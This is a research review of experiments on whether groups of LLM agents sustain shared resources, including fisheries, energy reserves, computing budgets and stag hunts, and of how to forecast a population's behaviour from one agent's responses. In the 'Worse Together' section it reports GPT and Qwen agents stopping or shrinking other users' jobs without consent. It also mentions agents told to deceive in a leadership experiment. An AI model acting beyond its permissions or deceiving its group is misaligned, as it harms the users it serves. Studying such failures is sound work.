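Newer models still fail in variants of GovSim. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each of five agents needed 7 tons a round to stay in the game. The lake could supply 50 tons a round and the agents needed only 35 in total, but the fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of the 40 runs. In 52.5 per cent of all runs, it lasted without any agent running out of fish. When the lake's capacity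 shrank to 65 tons during a run, these figures fell to 20 and 5 per cent.

Success in one version of the task doesn't reliably predict success in another. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of eight agents fishing a lake where the fish stock grew at a randomly varying rate. GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, never sustained the stock for all six rounds unless the group had a leader.

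How the resource is described also affects how long it lasts. GovSim presents the same mathematical problem as fishing, grazing sheep or polluting a river. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a Qwen3.5 model played it without being able to exchange messages. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the resource lasted on average 47 per cent of the 12 rounds as a fishery, 21 per cent as a pasture and 12 per cent as a river. This large framing effect needn't involve expectations about the other agents. Piatti and colleagues, who also found the fishery easiest, suggest that the other stories are harder to reason about because they involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass.

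Asking each agent to predict what the others would do had mixed results. Yuan and colleagues argue that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. One prediction method shortened average survival across the three stories from 27 to 16 per cent of the rounds, but two others lengthened it to 32 and 47 per cent. Yuan and colleagues' own method raised it to 85 per cent. In this method, each agent works out how the team should divide the resource and then takes its own share. This closely resembles team reasoning, so the instructions may have changed the agents' goals as well as how they coordinated.

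In none of these experiments did people play the same game as the AI agents. The human groups in the eight-player commons experiments faced a resource that did not carry over between rounds, so their results can't be used as a benchmark for the agents.

### A reserve that renews itself

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents that could neither talk nor see one another's past choices. Four copies of one model each managed an electricity user's supply. Every night an agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh), 3 of which it could do without. Its own daytime surplus covered 7.25 kWh, leaving 2.75 kWh to draw from a shared reserve, or 11 kWh for the group. An agent could also switch off some of its demand or give surplus power to the reserve. If the reserve ran short, the agents had to buy expensive power from the grid.

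The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. It explained that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agents to cooperate. They didn't know there would be 24 rounds.

The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started with 30. When it held *S* kWh, it gained *rS*(1 − *S*/60) kWh each day, which is highest when *S* is 30. The researchers changed only the renewal rate *r*, so that peak renewal was above, equal to or below the 11 kWh the agents needed. They measured how far the reserve fell, on average, below 30 kWh.

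**Average shortfall in the reserve**

| | Peak renewal 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 35.5% | 57.6% |
| *Self-interested users, future weight 0.95* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Self-interested users, future weight 0.90* | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 58.2% |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when renewal could cover their needs, and overdrew it when it couldn't. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs emptied the reserve, typically between the 14th and 20th rounds. The reserve would have held steady if each agent had cut its use by roughly half a kilowatt-hour a night. The same agents later had to make up for the overuse by buying power from the grid, with at least 93 per cent of that power bought in the second half of the run.

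The bottom two rows of the table show how self-interested users would behave in a calculated approximate equilibrium. These users would preserve the reserve in every condition if they gave the next round a weight of 0.94 or more, but would deplete it under scarcity if the weight were 0.90. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion.

### An equilibrium or a mistake?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion a coordination failure, meaning that independent choices caused avoidable harm. This definition covers more than getting stuck in the worse of two equilibria. Their calculation finds one approximate equilibrium for each weight and doesn't rule out others, so it doesn't show whether depletion is also an equilibrium when users care a great deal about the future.

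A rough calculation suggests that it sometimes isn't. Suppose that peak renewal is 10 kWh, the reserve is half full and the other three agents always draw all they need. As in the researchers' scoring, switching off 1 kWh costs an agent 0.5. Ignoring wear on the reserve, the fourth agent can compare two plans:

1. The others draw 8.25 kWh a night, leaving 1.75 of the 10 that the reserve gains. The fourth agent can keep the reserve steady by drawing 1.75 and switching off 1 kWh. This costs 0.5 a round, or 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10 in total at a weight of 0.95.
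2. If it draws its full 2.75 instead, the reserve runs out in the 14th round. It must then switch off 2.75 kWh every night, at a cost of 1.375 a round. Counting the delay, the total is about 14.

The fourth agent does better by holding back even when no other agent does, so universal overuse is not an equilibrium. As in the snowdrift game, but unlike in a stag hunt, the fear that others will defect is a reason for restraint. At a weight of 0.90, however, the totals are 5 for holding back and about 3.4 for drawing freely, so overuse becomes the better reply.

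When peak renewal is 9.17 kWh, the fourth agent has to give up more to save the reserve on its own. At a weight of 0.95, it loses about 18 by holding back and about 17 by drawing freely, so overuse by everyone may be an equilibrium. At 0.99, holding back is clearly better again.

So the same depletion could be a mistake by patient agents or an equilibrium among impatient ones. At a weight of 0.90, the problem resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because a planner acting for all four users would still preserve the reserve. The prompt specified no weight, and an agent that expected the run to end after about ten rounds would have some reason to draw freely. The researchers acknowledge that poor planning, misunderstanding of the renewal process and failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern.

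In the scarcest condition, giving the models more time to reason reduced Gemini's shortfall from 45.5 to 10.2 per cent, which suggests that much of Gemini's overuse was a mistake. GPT and Grok did not improve.

### One agent for everybody or one for each user

Agents may also waste a shared resource because nobody decides who should give way. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models on 77 scenarios in four settings where people's requests competed. Either a single agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another.

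**Share of the best possible result, for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5**

| What the users shared | Scenarios | One agent for all | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 25 | 64% and 32% | 30% and 12% |
| Queue for merging software changes | 3 | 92% and 93% | 81% and 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 24 | 84.3% and 74.2% | 70.5% and 65.3% |

The remaining 25 scenarios involved group food orders and travel bookings, where the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. Separate agents that could not send messages got only 7 and 2 per cent of the best result from the computing budget. In the clinic, however, teams that could not send messages usually did at least as well as those that could, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

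Some of these losses came from inaction. As computing teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. The GPT and Qwen agents more often interfered with one another. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

A single agent sees every request and can settle the conflicts itself, so the gap between it and the teams measures how much is lost by dividing control. The gap doesn't show that the teams had reached a bad equilibrium, but clearer rules about who should give way recovered much of the loss. In the merge queue, both models rose to 97 per cent, above the single agent, when the agents were told the release manager's order of priority and a team lead dropped the last item.

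### Leaders, laws and fixed cooperators

Leaders also helped in the fishery experiment by Faulkner and colleagues. Across all three models tested, elected leaders more than doubled the average time the lake lasted when agents could be honest or were told to deceive. With a permanent leader told to value the group's reward, eight GPT-4o agents lasted an average of 5.8 of six rounds, compared with 1.1 under a competitive leader. Candidates also fished, so some of the improvement under elections may have come from generous candidates taking less.

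Rehm instead let the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of runs that lasted without any agent running out from 52.5 to 75 per cent, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Lawmaking made little difference under scarcity. In the harshest version, where the lake could feed only four of the five agents, they often proposed removing a member but rarely agreed to it. In a separate test, agents approved a removal law 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the member it would remove immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effect.

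Another approach is to add agents that always cooperate. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put zero, one or two such agents into groups of ten playing a public-good game. The other players were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In each of ten rounds, players chose what share of their wealth to contribute. The experimenters tripled the total and divided it equally, so players got back only 0.3 tokens for each token they contributed.

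Without the programs, the share contributed fell by about 3 percentage points a round. With one program, the decline almost stopped, and with two, the share rose by about 1 point a round.

Because wealth carried over between rounds, expecting others to contribute could make contributing worthwhile. If the other nine players always give half their wealth, a token that a player contributes makes those nine richer, so they give more in later rounds. The contributor gets back 0.3 tokens immediately, about 0.4 in the next round and 0.75 in the one after, for a total of about 1.45. But if only the two programs contribute, the token returns at most 0.75 in total, however long the game lasts. Two fixed cooperators therefore can't make giving profitable by themselves, but they might help to sustain it if others respond.

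The models gave less relative to what they expected from others, and Hu and colleagues conclude from this that the models became more inclined to free-ride. That evidence is weaker than it looks. If everyone gives half, replacing two of a player's nine partners with programs that give everything raises the partners' average by 11 percentage points, so a player who kept giving half would appear less generous relative to the group.

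When the models next played a single round with strangers and no programs, their earlier experience with the programs had no significant overall effect on how much they gave. This result fits better with the models responding to their surroundings than with a lasting change in their values.

### Mechanisms that protect cooperators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to make cooperation worthwhile for agents told to maximise their own points. Six models played four social dilemmas against one another. Without any of these methods, nearly all of them defected. The table shows their points on a scale where 0 per cent is what they would get if everyone defected and 100 per cent is what they would get if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which higher-scoring models become more common.

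**How much of the gain from cooperation the models achieved**

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Playing the same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, with a record of their past choices | 32% | Not tested |
| The same, with a record of their partners' choices too | 23% | Not tested |
| Letting a mediator choose | 70% | 100% |
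| Signing a contract with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

In theory, every mechanism can support cooperation as an equilibrium if the record of past choices is long enough and there is a high enough chance of another round in which those choices matter. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The mechanisms differ in how much a player risks by cooperating.

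In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, Trigger is a better choice than Always Defect if a player is more than 25 per cent sure that the other will use it too. A mediator can remove the risk of cooperating alone by cooperating for both players if both delegate, and defecting for anyone who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns a player less than defecting would. A contract can go further. If both players sign an agreement that a lone defector pays the cooperator 2, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

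This may help explain why contracts and mediators worked best, although weaker models sometimes had difficulty using them. In a separate stag hunt without any mechanism, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to play the better equilibrium. Every mechanism except contracts solved the problem for GPT-4o and the small Qwen model.

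## How can one predict the equilibrium of an automated population?

An operator who plans to run many copies of an AI agent on a shared resource can study one copy first. Experimenters can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times and change only what they tell it about the other agents, which they could never do with a person. If the answers show how an agent responds when others cooperate, the experimenters can use simple arithmetic to forecast how the population will behave.

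### From one agent's answers to a group's outcome

Suppose that many copies of an agent use a resource in rounds, and that after each round they all learn what share of the group held back. The forecast takes three steps:

1. Give one agent the prompt it will have in use, tell it that a certain share of the others cooperated in the last round, and record how often it cooperates. Repeating this for shares from 0 to 100 per cent gives a response curve.
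2. Find the shares that reproduce themselves. If agents who see 30 per cent cooperation cooperate 30 per cent of the time, the share stays at 30 per cent. On a graph, these are the points where the response curve crosses the diagonal. Where a rising curve is flatter than the diagonal, the crossing is stable, because small disturbances shrink from round to round. Where the curve is steeper, disturbances grow and the crossing is a tipping point.
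3. Ask agents with no history what they would do under the planned wording. Their rate of cooperation is the population's starting share, and the forecast depends on which side of the tipping point it falls.

Take an invented agent that sees a share *x* of the others cooperate and then cooperates with probability

1/(1 + exp(−8(*x* − 0.6)))

This is an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 0.6, where the agent is as likely to cooperate as to defect. It crosses the diagonal at about 0.01, 0.715 and 0.94, with slopes of about 0.07, 1.63 and 0.47. The crossings at 0.01 and 0.94 are stable because the slope there is below 1, and 0.715 is the tipping point.

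**Share of agents cooperating, from two starting points**

| Round | Start at 65% | Start at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 | 50% | 79% |
| 4 | 31% | 83% |
| 5 | 9% | 86% |
| 6 | 2% | 89% |
| Long run | 1% | 94% |

If two names for the game produced these starting shares, the shares would differ by 10 points in the first round and by 93 points at the end.

A name can also move the curve. If a friendlier name lowers the midpoint from 0.60 to 0.55, the tipping point falls to about 0.60, so a group that starts at 65 per cent succeeds. If a less friendly name raises the midpoint to 0.65, the only crossing left is the one near zero, and cooperation collapses wherever it starts. An operator therefore has to measure the curve separately under each wording.

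The calculation assumes a very large population. In a group of 20 that starts at 75 per cent cooperation, each agent has a 77 per cent chance of cooperating in the next round. There is about a 31 per cent chance that 14 or fewer will cooperate, which would put the group below the tipping point. In a group of 1,000, the chance of falling below it in the next round is less than 1 in 10,000.

Measurement error matters most near the tipping point. If 140 of 200 answers are cooperative, the true starting share could easily be 6 points above or below 70 per cent, so the forecast could be either cooperation or collapse. Narrowing the margin to 1.5 points would take about 3,600 answers.

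The idea goes back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. In his best-known example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the riot would stop at one rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical. For a mixed population, the response curve gives the share of people whose thresholds are met at each level of cooperation.

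Behaviour settles at a stable crossing, which need not be a Nash equilibrium. Some agents in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game gave about 20 units at every level of risk, and they would probably have a nearly flat curve in many settings. Such a curve crosses the diagonal only once, so there is no tipping point for a frame to push the group across.

### Testing forecasts against simulated populations

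*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested a version of this method on posts spreading through a social network. Each of 1,000 copies of a small open model, Mistral 7B, decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. To measure the response, the researchers put each combination of numbers to a single agent 200 times, which took about two million queries per post. The forecasts closely matched the simulated populations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach at least half of the agents.

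The close match is unsurprising, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, but forecasts that ignored one of those numbers failed. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, whereas one that saw 20 of 100 did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Forecasts based on the percentage alone missed the final share by 17 to 38 points on average in networks with a few very well-connected agents. So an operator who measures how agents respond to "20 per cent cooperated" can't assume they will respond the same way to "2 out of 10 cooperated".

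The tipping point also depended on the content of the post. In one type of network, it ranged from 6 to 21 per cent of agents sharing the post at the start. The four posts made different political claims, so they differed in more than framing, but the agents' instructions were otherwise the same.

How often agents decide also affects the forecast. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of sharing at each of five decisions has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of sharing at least once. Agents in this experiment couldn't take back a post, so Baumann and Starnini combined the probabilities from all of an agent's decisions before applying the theory. For a commons where agents choose afresh every round, the forecast should use the curve for a single decision.

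De Marzo, Castellano and García (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agents choosing between two equally good options. If agents treat the options alike, the tipping point is at one half, and the group reaches consensus only if the curve is steeper than the diagonal there. They found that the steepness depends on the model and the group size, and that coordination fails beyond a critical size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this limit to agents being worse at recognising narrow majorities in larger groups, although they recognised a majority of 75 to 25 at every group size tested. A curve measured for 10 agents may therefore be steeper than the curve for 1,000.

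Agents that see only their neighbours can also get stuck between the two outcomes. In one network in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), ChatGPT agents followed the majority of their neighbours effectively but reached consensus in only 18 of 30 runs. Mistral Large agents that failed to agree had mostly settled into clusters of the same colour. More detailed models can predict behaviour in some networks. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fitted equations first developed for magnets to groups of agents exchanging opinions, and the equations predicted behaviour on new questions and in types of network not used for fitting.

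An operator can also check whether the starting share matters by comparing where groups start with where they finish, as *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) proposes. Suppose a model has a built-in pull towards 70 per cent. If the pull is weak, groups that start at 20 and 80 per cent might finish at 25 and 79. If it is strong, they might finish at 65 and 71, and a frame that changed only the starting share would have little effect on the final one. This calculation assumes that agents average one another's positions. If there were a tipping point instead, two groups with similar starting shares on either side of it would finish far apart.

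### When copies make the same choice

The forecast treats each agent's choice as a separate draw from the same probabilities. Copies of one model may all have a high probability of making the same mistake. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to run on either of two servers before a deadline. In the main test, nine jobs remained and there was time for one more attempt. The larger server, which had just recovered from a failure, could take six jobs, and the smaller server could take two.

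When the agents received a record showing that the larger server worked again, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all their requests there. About six jobs finished instead of the possible eight, while the smaller server went unused. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake and sent most requests to the smaller server.

The agents had not settled on a bad equilibrium, because all nine choosing the larger server isn't an equilibrium. If the other eight choose it, an agent has a six-in-nine chance of success by joining them but is certain to succeed at the smaller server.

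Even so, measured response probabilities predicted the waste well. For 72 versions of the final decision, the researchers used 11 groups to estimate how often agents chose each option, then predicted how many jobs a twelfth group would finish if its members chose independently. In 38 versions the choices never varied, so the prediction was trivial. In the other 34, the mean gap between the predicted and actual average number of finished jobs was only 0.056. Agents could crowd onto one server without influencing one another, because identical prompts made them all likely to choose it. The test compared only averages, so it doesn't show whether the method also predicts how much individual groups vary.

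Giving the agents different information helped some models. When each Sol agent saw a different, unexplained random number, the groups finished 7.25 jobs instead of 6.00. Gemini's groups improved from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine agents saw the same number, Sol finished only 5.12 jobs and Gemini 5.50. Haiku and Luna hardly responded to the numbers. Acting alike could help copies cooperate in a stag hunt, but it is a handicap in any commons where some users must give way to others.

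A population may also fail to settle when agents avoid what others have just chosen. In another test, both servers worked throughout and Luna agents could see the previous round's traffic. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose the larger server. The ten it rejected then all switched to the smaller one, and the eight rejected there all switched back. A response curve that falls steeply enough produces swings like these.

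Measurements can also go out of date. Given the same prompt, without the record of recovery, Luna sent 27 per cent of requests to the larger server in one set of runs and 52 per cent in another. In the invented example, a difference of 10 points was enough to separate success from collapse.

### Conventions and committed minorities

An agent's first choice may reveal little about which outcome its group will reach. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. Each agent picked a letter, gained 100 points if its partner picked the same one and lost 50 if not. It remembered its last five encounters. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and each of three Llama models, the groups all settled on a shared letter, usually within about 15 rounds, but they settled on some letters far more often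 than others.

This happened even when single agents had no initial preference. A Llama 3.1 agent offered Q and M at first chose each about half the time. It nearly always kept its letter after a match and nearly always switched after a mismatch. But after two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, whereas one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this gave M an advantage that would not have shown up in a test of agents without any history.

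Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, dealt with this problem by measuring a model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, which let them simulate far larger populations without querying the model again. Early luck often decided the outcome in small groups, but above a certain size every population that reached agreement chose the same word. In one GPT-4o example, populations settled on the stronger word in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest size shown and in every run at the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

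Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group held to its convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the convention. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker convention even when none were added. Laboratory experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 per cent for human groups.

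The same calculation works for cooperation. If a share *c* of a population always cooperates and the rest follow the invented response curve, the share cooperating in the next round is *c* + (1 − *c*) times the height of the curve. About 29 per cent of the population must then be committed cooperators to lift it out of failure. This is far below the tipping point of 71.5 per cent because each agent they win over helps to persuade others.

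### Messages and visibility in stag hunts

Messages could move a population past its tipping point before anyone acts. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used a stag hunt in which four players earned 10 each if they all hunted the stag. If anyone didn't, the stag hunters earned nothing, while hunting hare always earned 3. A player should hunt the stag if there is at least a 30 per cent chance that the other three all will. If those three decide independently, each must be at least about 67 per cent likely to hunt it.

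**Share of choices to hunt the stag**

| Group | Without messages | After one-word messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs from the same model families | 52.2% | 100% |

GPT-4o and o1-preview likewise went from no cooperation to full cooperation. But this was an easy test of whether talk helps, because a hare hunter earned 3 whatever the others did. It had no reason to mislead them, so Aumann's objection to promises did not apply. The prompt for the messages also told agents to send a word that would help them coordinate, and the silent groups did not get this hint.

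Talk was less useful in a public-good game where players could pay to punish one another. One-word messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered average earnings from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. If nobody had contributed or punished, each player would have earned 200. When Madmoun and Lahlou raised the multiplier on contributions from 1.6 to 4, messages brought contributions to 100 per cent. But with four players, each contributed token now returned exactly one token to its contributor, so contributing no longer reduced a player's own earnings.

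False information reduced agents' willingness to cooperate less than the final outcomes suggested. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, five copies of a model chose in turn, and the hunt succeeded if at least three chose the stag. The researchers secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the result. With one agent reversed, 97 per cent of hunts succeeded, compared with 12 per cent with four reversed. Most of this drop is arithmetic rather than a tipping point, since reversing four choices turns a unanimous vote for the stag into a single vote. Judged by the agents' original choices, 78 per cent of the hunts with four reversals would have succeeded.

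Agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag when the record showed that everybody had chosen it than when it showed that nobody had. A straight line with that slope crosses the diagonal only once, so it has no tipping point, but the slope is an average over seven models, and some of them could have a steeper curve. Simple threshold rules matched 83 to 85 per cent of the agents' choices, but always predicting the stag would have matched many of them too. The prompt told agents to help the group reach the best equilibrium, which probably raised cooperation.

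Letting agents see more of one another's past choices doesn't necessarily help. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small Qwen2.5 model play six games and varied whose past choices each agent could see. In the stag hunt, the agents coordinated on the stag however little they saw, so seeing more could not improve the result. In a public-good game, groups did best when agents saw no individual choices, because agents that saw one another's choices tended to copy low contributions.

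A public-good game with a threshold gave a less regular result. The group's total score was 3,628 with no visibility, 3,057 with 40 of the 90 possible links between agents, 3,572 with 70 links and 2,793 with all 90. The researchers suggest that seeing others spreads free-riding but can also help a group reach its target. Scores also depended on who saw whom. In the games where private and group interests conflicted, agents divided into two clusters joined by a bridge scored 13 to 33 per cent less than agents in the best arrangement. All of these results come from one small model.

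### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and comes to favour those that have brought it higher rewards. The simplest way to train several agents is to let each learn independently, treating the others as part of its surroundings. In a stag hunt, independent learners often settle on the risk-dominant outcome.

For example, in the lagoon where the two rankings conflict, two crews that hold back earn 90 each, and two that take freely earn 60 each. If only one takes freely, it earns 75 and the other earns 30. Learners that begin by choosing at random earn an average of 60 when they hold back and 67.5 when they take freely, the risk-dominant action, so both start to take freely more often. Holding back then earns even less, and they rarely discover that they could both earn 90. Learners that begin with cooperative partners could still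 learn to hold back.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, found that making one agent prosocial, so that it also valued its partners' rewards, could help the whole group. In the lagoon, a crew that counts both crews' earnings equally gets a reward of 180 when both hold back, 105 when only one does and 120 when neither does. Against a random partner, it averages 142.5 by holding back and 112.5 by taking freely. Its basin of attraction for holding back rises from 1/3 to 5/6. Once it has learned to hold back, its selfish partner earns more by doing the same. The approach also raised the chance of a good outcome in more complex games, including some that agents learned from images alone.

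Newer work shows that the result depends on the learning rule. In the stag hunt in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), two stag hunters earned 4 each, a lone stag hunter earned nothing, and a hare hunter always earned 2. Both actions therefore earn 2 on average against a partner choosing at random, so neither is risk dominant in a single round, and the agents' caution could decide between them. Less cautious learners settled on the stag, with a combined return near 60, and the most cautious settled on hares, with a return near 20. The cautious agents gave up the better outcome but lost little when a partner behaved erratically.

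Designers can also change when agents experiment. In the stag hunt of *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the payoffs are 4 for hunting the stag together, 3 for hunting a hare and 1 for hunting the stag alone. Rare mistakes that are equally likely in every situation favour hunting hares in this game. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) instead describes learners that experiment less when they are doing well. If all players follow the same version of this rule, long-run play favours the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off player, which in a stag hunt is the cooperative one.

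### Which human predictors carry over?

Early choices matter for AI agents as they do for people, at least in small groups, and many agents cooperate more after seeing cooperation. Talk also helps when players have no reason to lie. None of the experiments with AI agents covered here tested promises in a stag hunt where a defector gains from being believed. In experiments with people, the results for that case differed between Manchester and Barcelona.

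Whether selfish players have a cooperative equilibrium at all is the best predictor of cooperation in human groups, but it is less reliable for AI agents, as the collective-risk game showed. The size of the basin of attraction also helps to predict human cooperation. Nobody has run an equivalent of Dal Bó and colleagues' 16-game experiment with current AI agents, and the stag hunts above give little reason to assume that basin size would predict their behaviour equally well. In Ilami and Heydari's game, each of the ten agents earned 20 if all chose the stag, while choosing the hare guaranteed 12. An agent that treated the others as independent would need to be about 94 per cent sure that each would choose the stag, yet the agents, all copies of one model, cooperated. Madmoun and Lahlou's four agents, each a different model, needed to be only about 67 per cent sure, but never cooperated without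 messages. Sharing a model may matter more than the payoffs, though this comparison can't isolate the cause because the models and prompts also differed.

Experiments on conventions show that group size matters for AI agents, but they used options of equal value, so they don't show whether cooperation in a stag hunt declines as more agents join. Theory predicts this decline for people when one defector can spoil the result.

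Precedents can carry over between games if agents are told about them. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play a series of simpler games before the public-good game with punishment, and gave them strategic lessons that another AI model had drawn from the results. These agents earned 27 per cent less than agents that had played no earlier games, and many cited the inevitability of betrayal. When the researchers replaced the lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", agents that had played the same simpler games earned 19 per cent more than those that had played none. So a summary of past failures may lower cooperation in a new game even when the new payoffs would support it.

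None of these experiments tested whether a new name can move AI agents past the tipping point of a commons with two equilibria. The closest evidence is that changing the text of a political post changed how many initial sharers it needed, but the agents in that case had no shared resource to lose.
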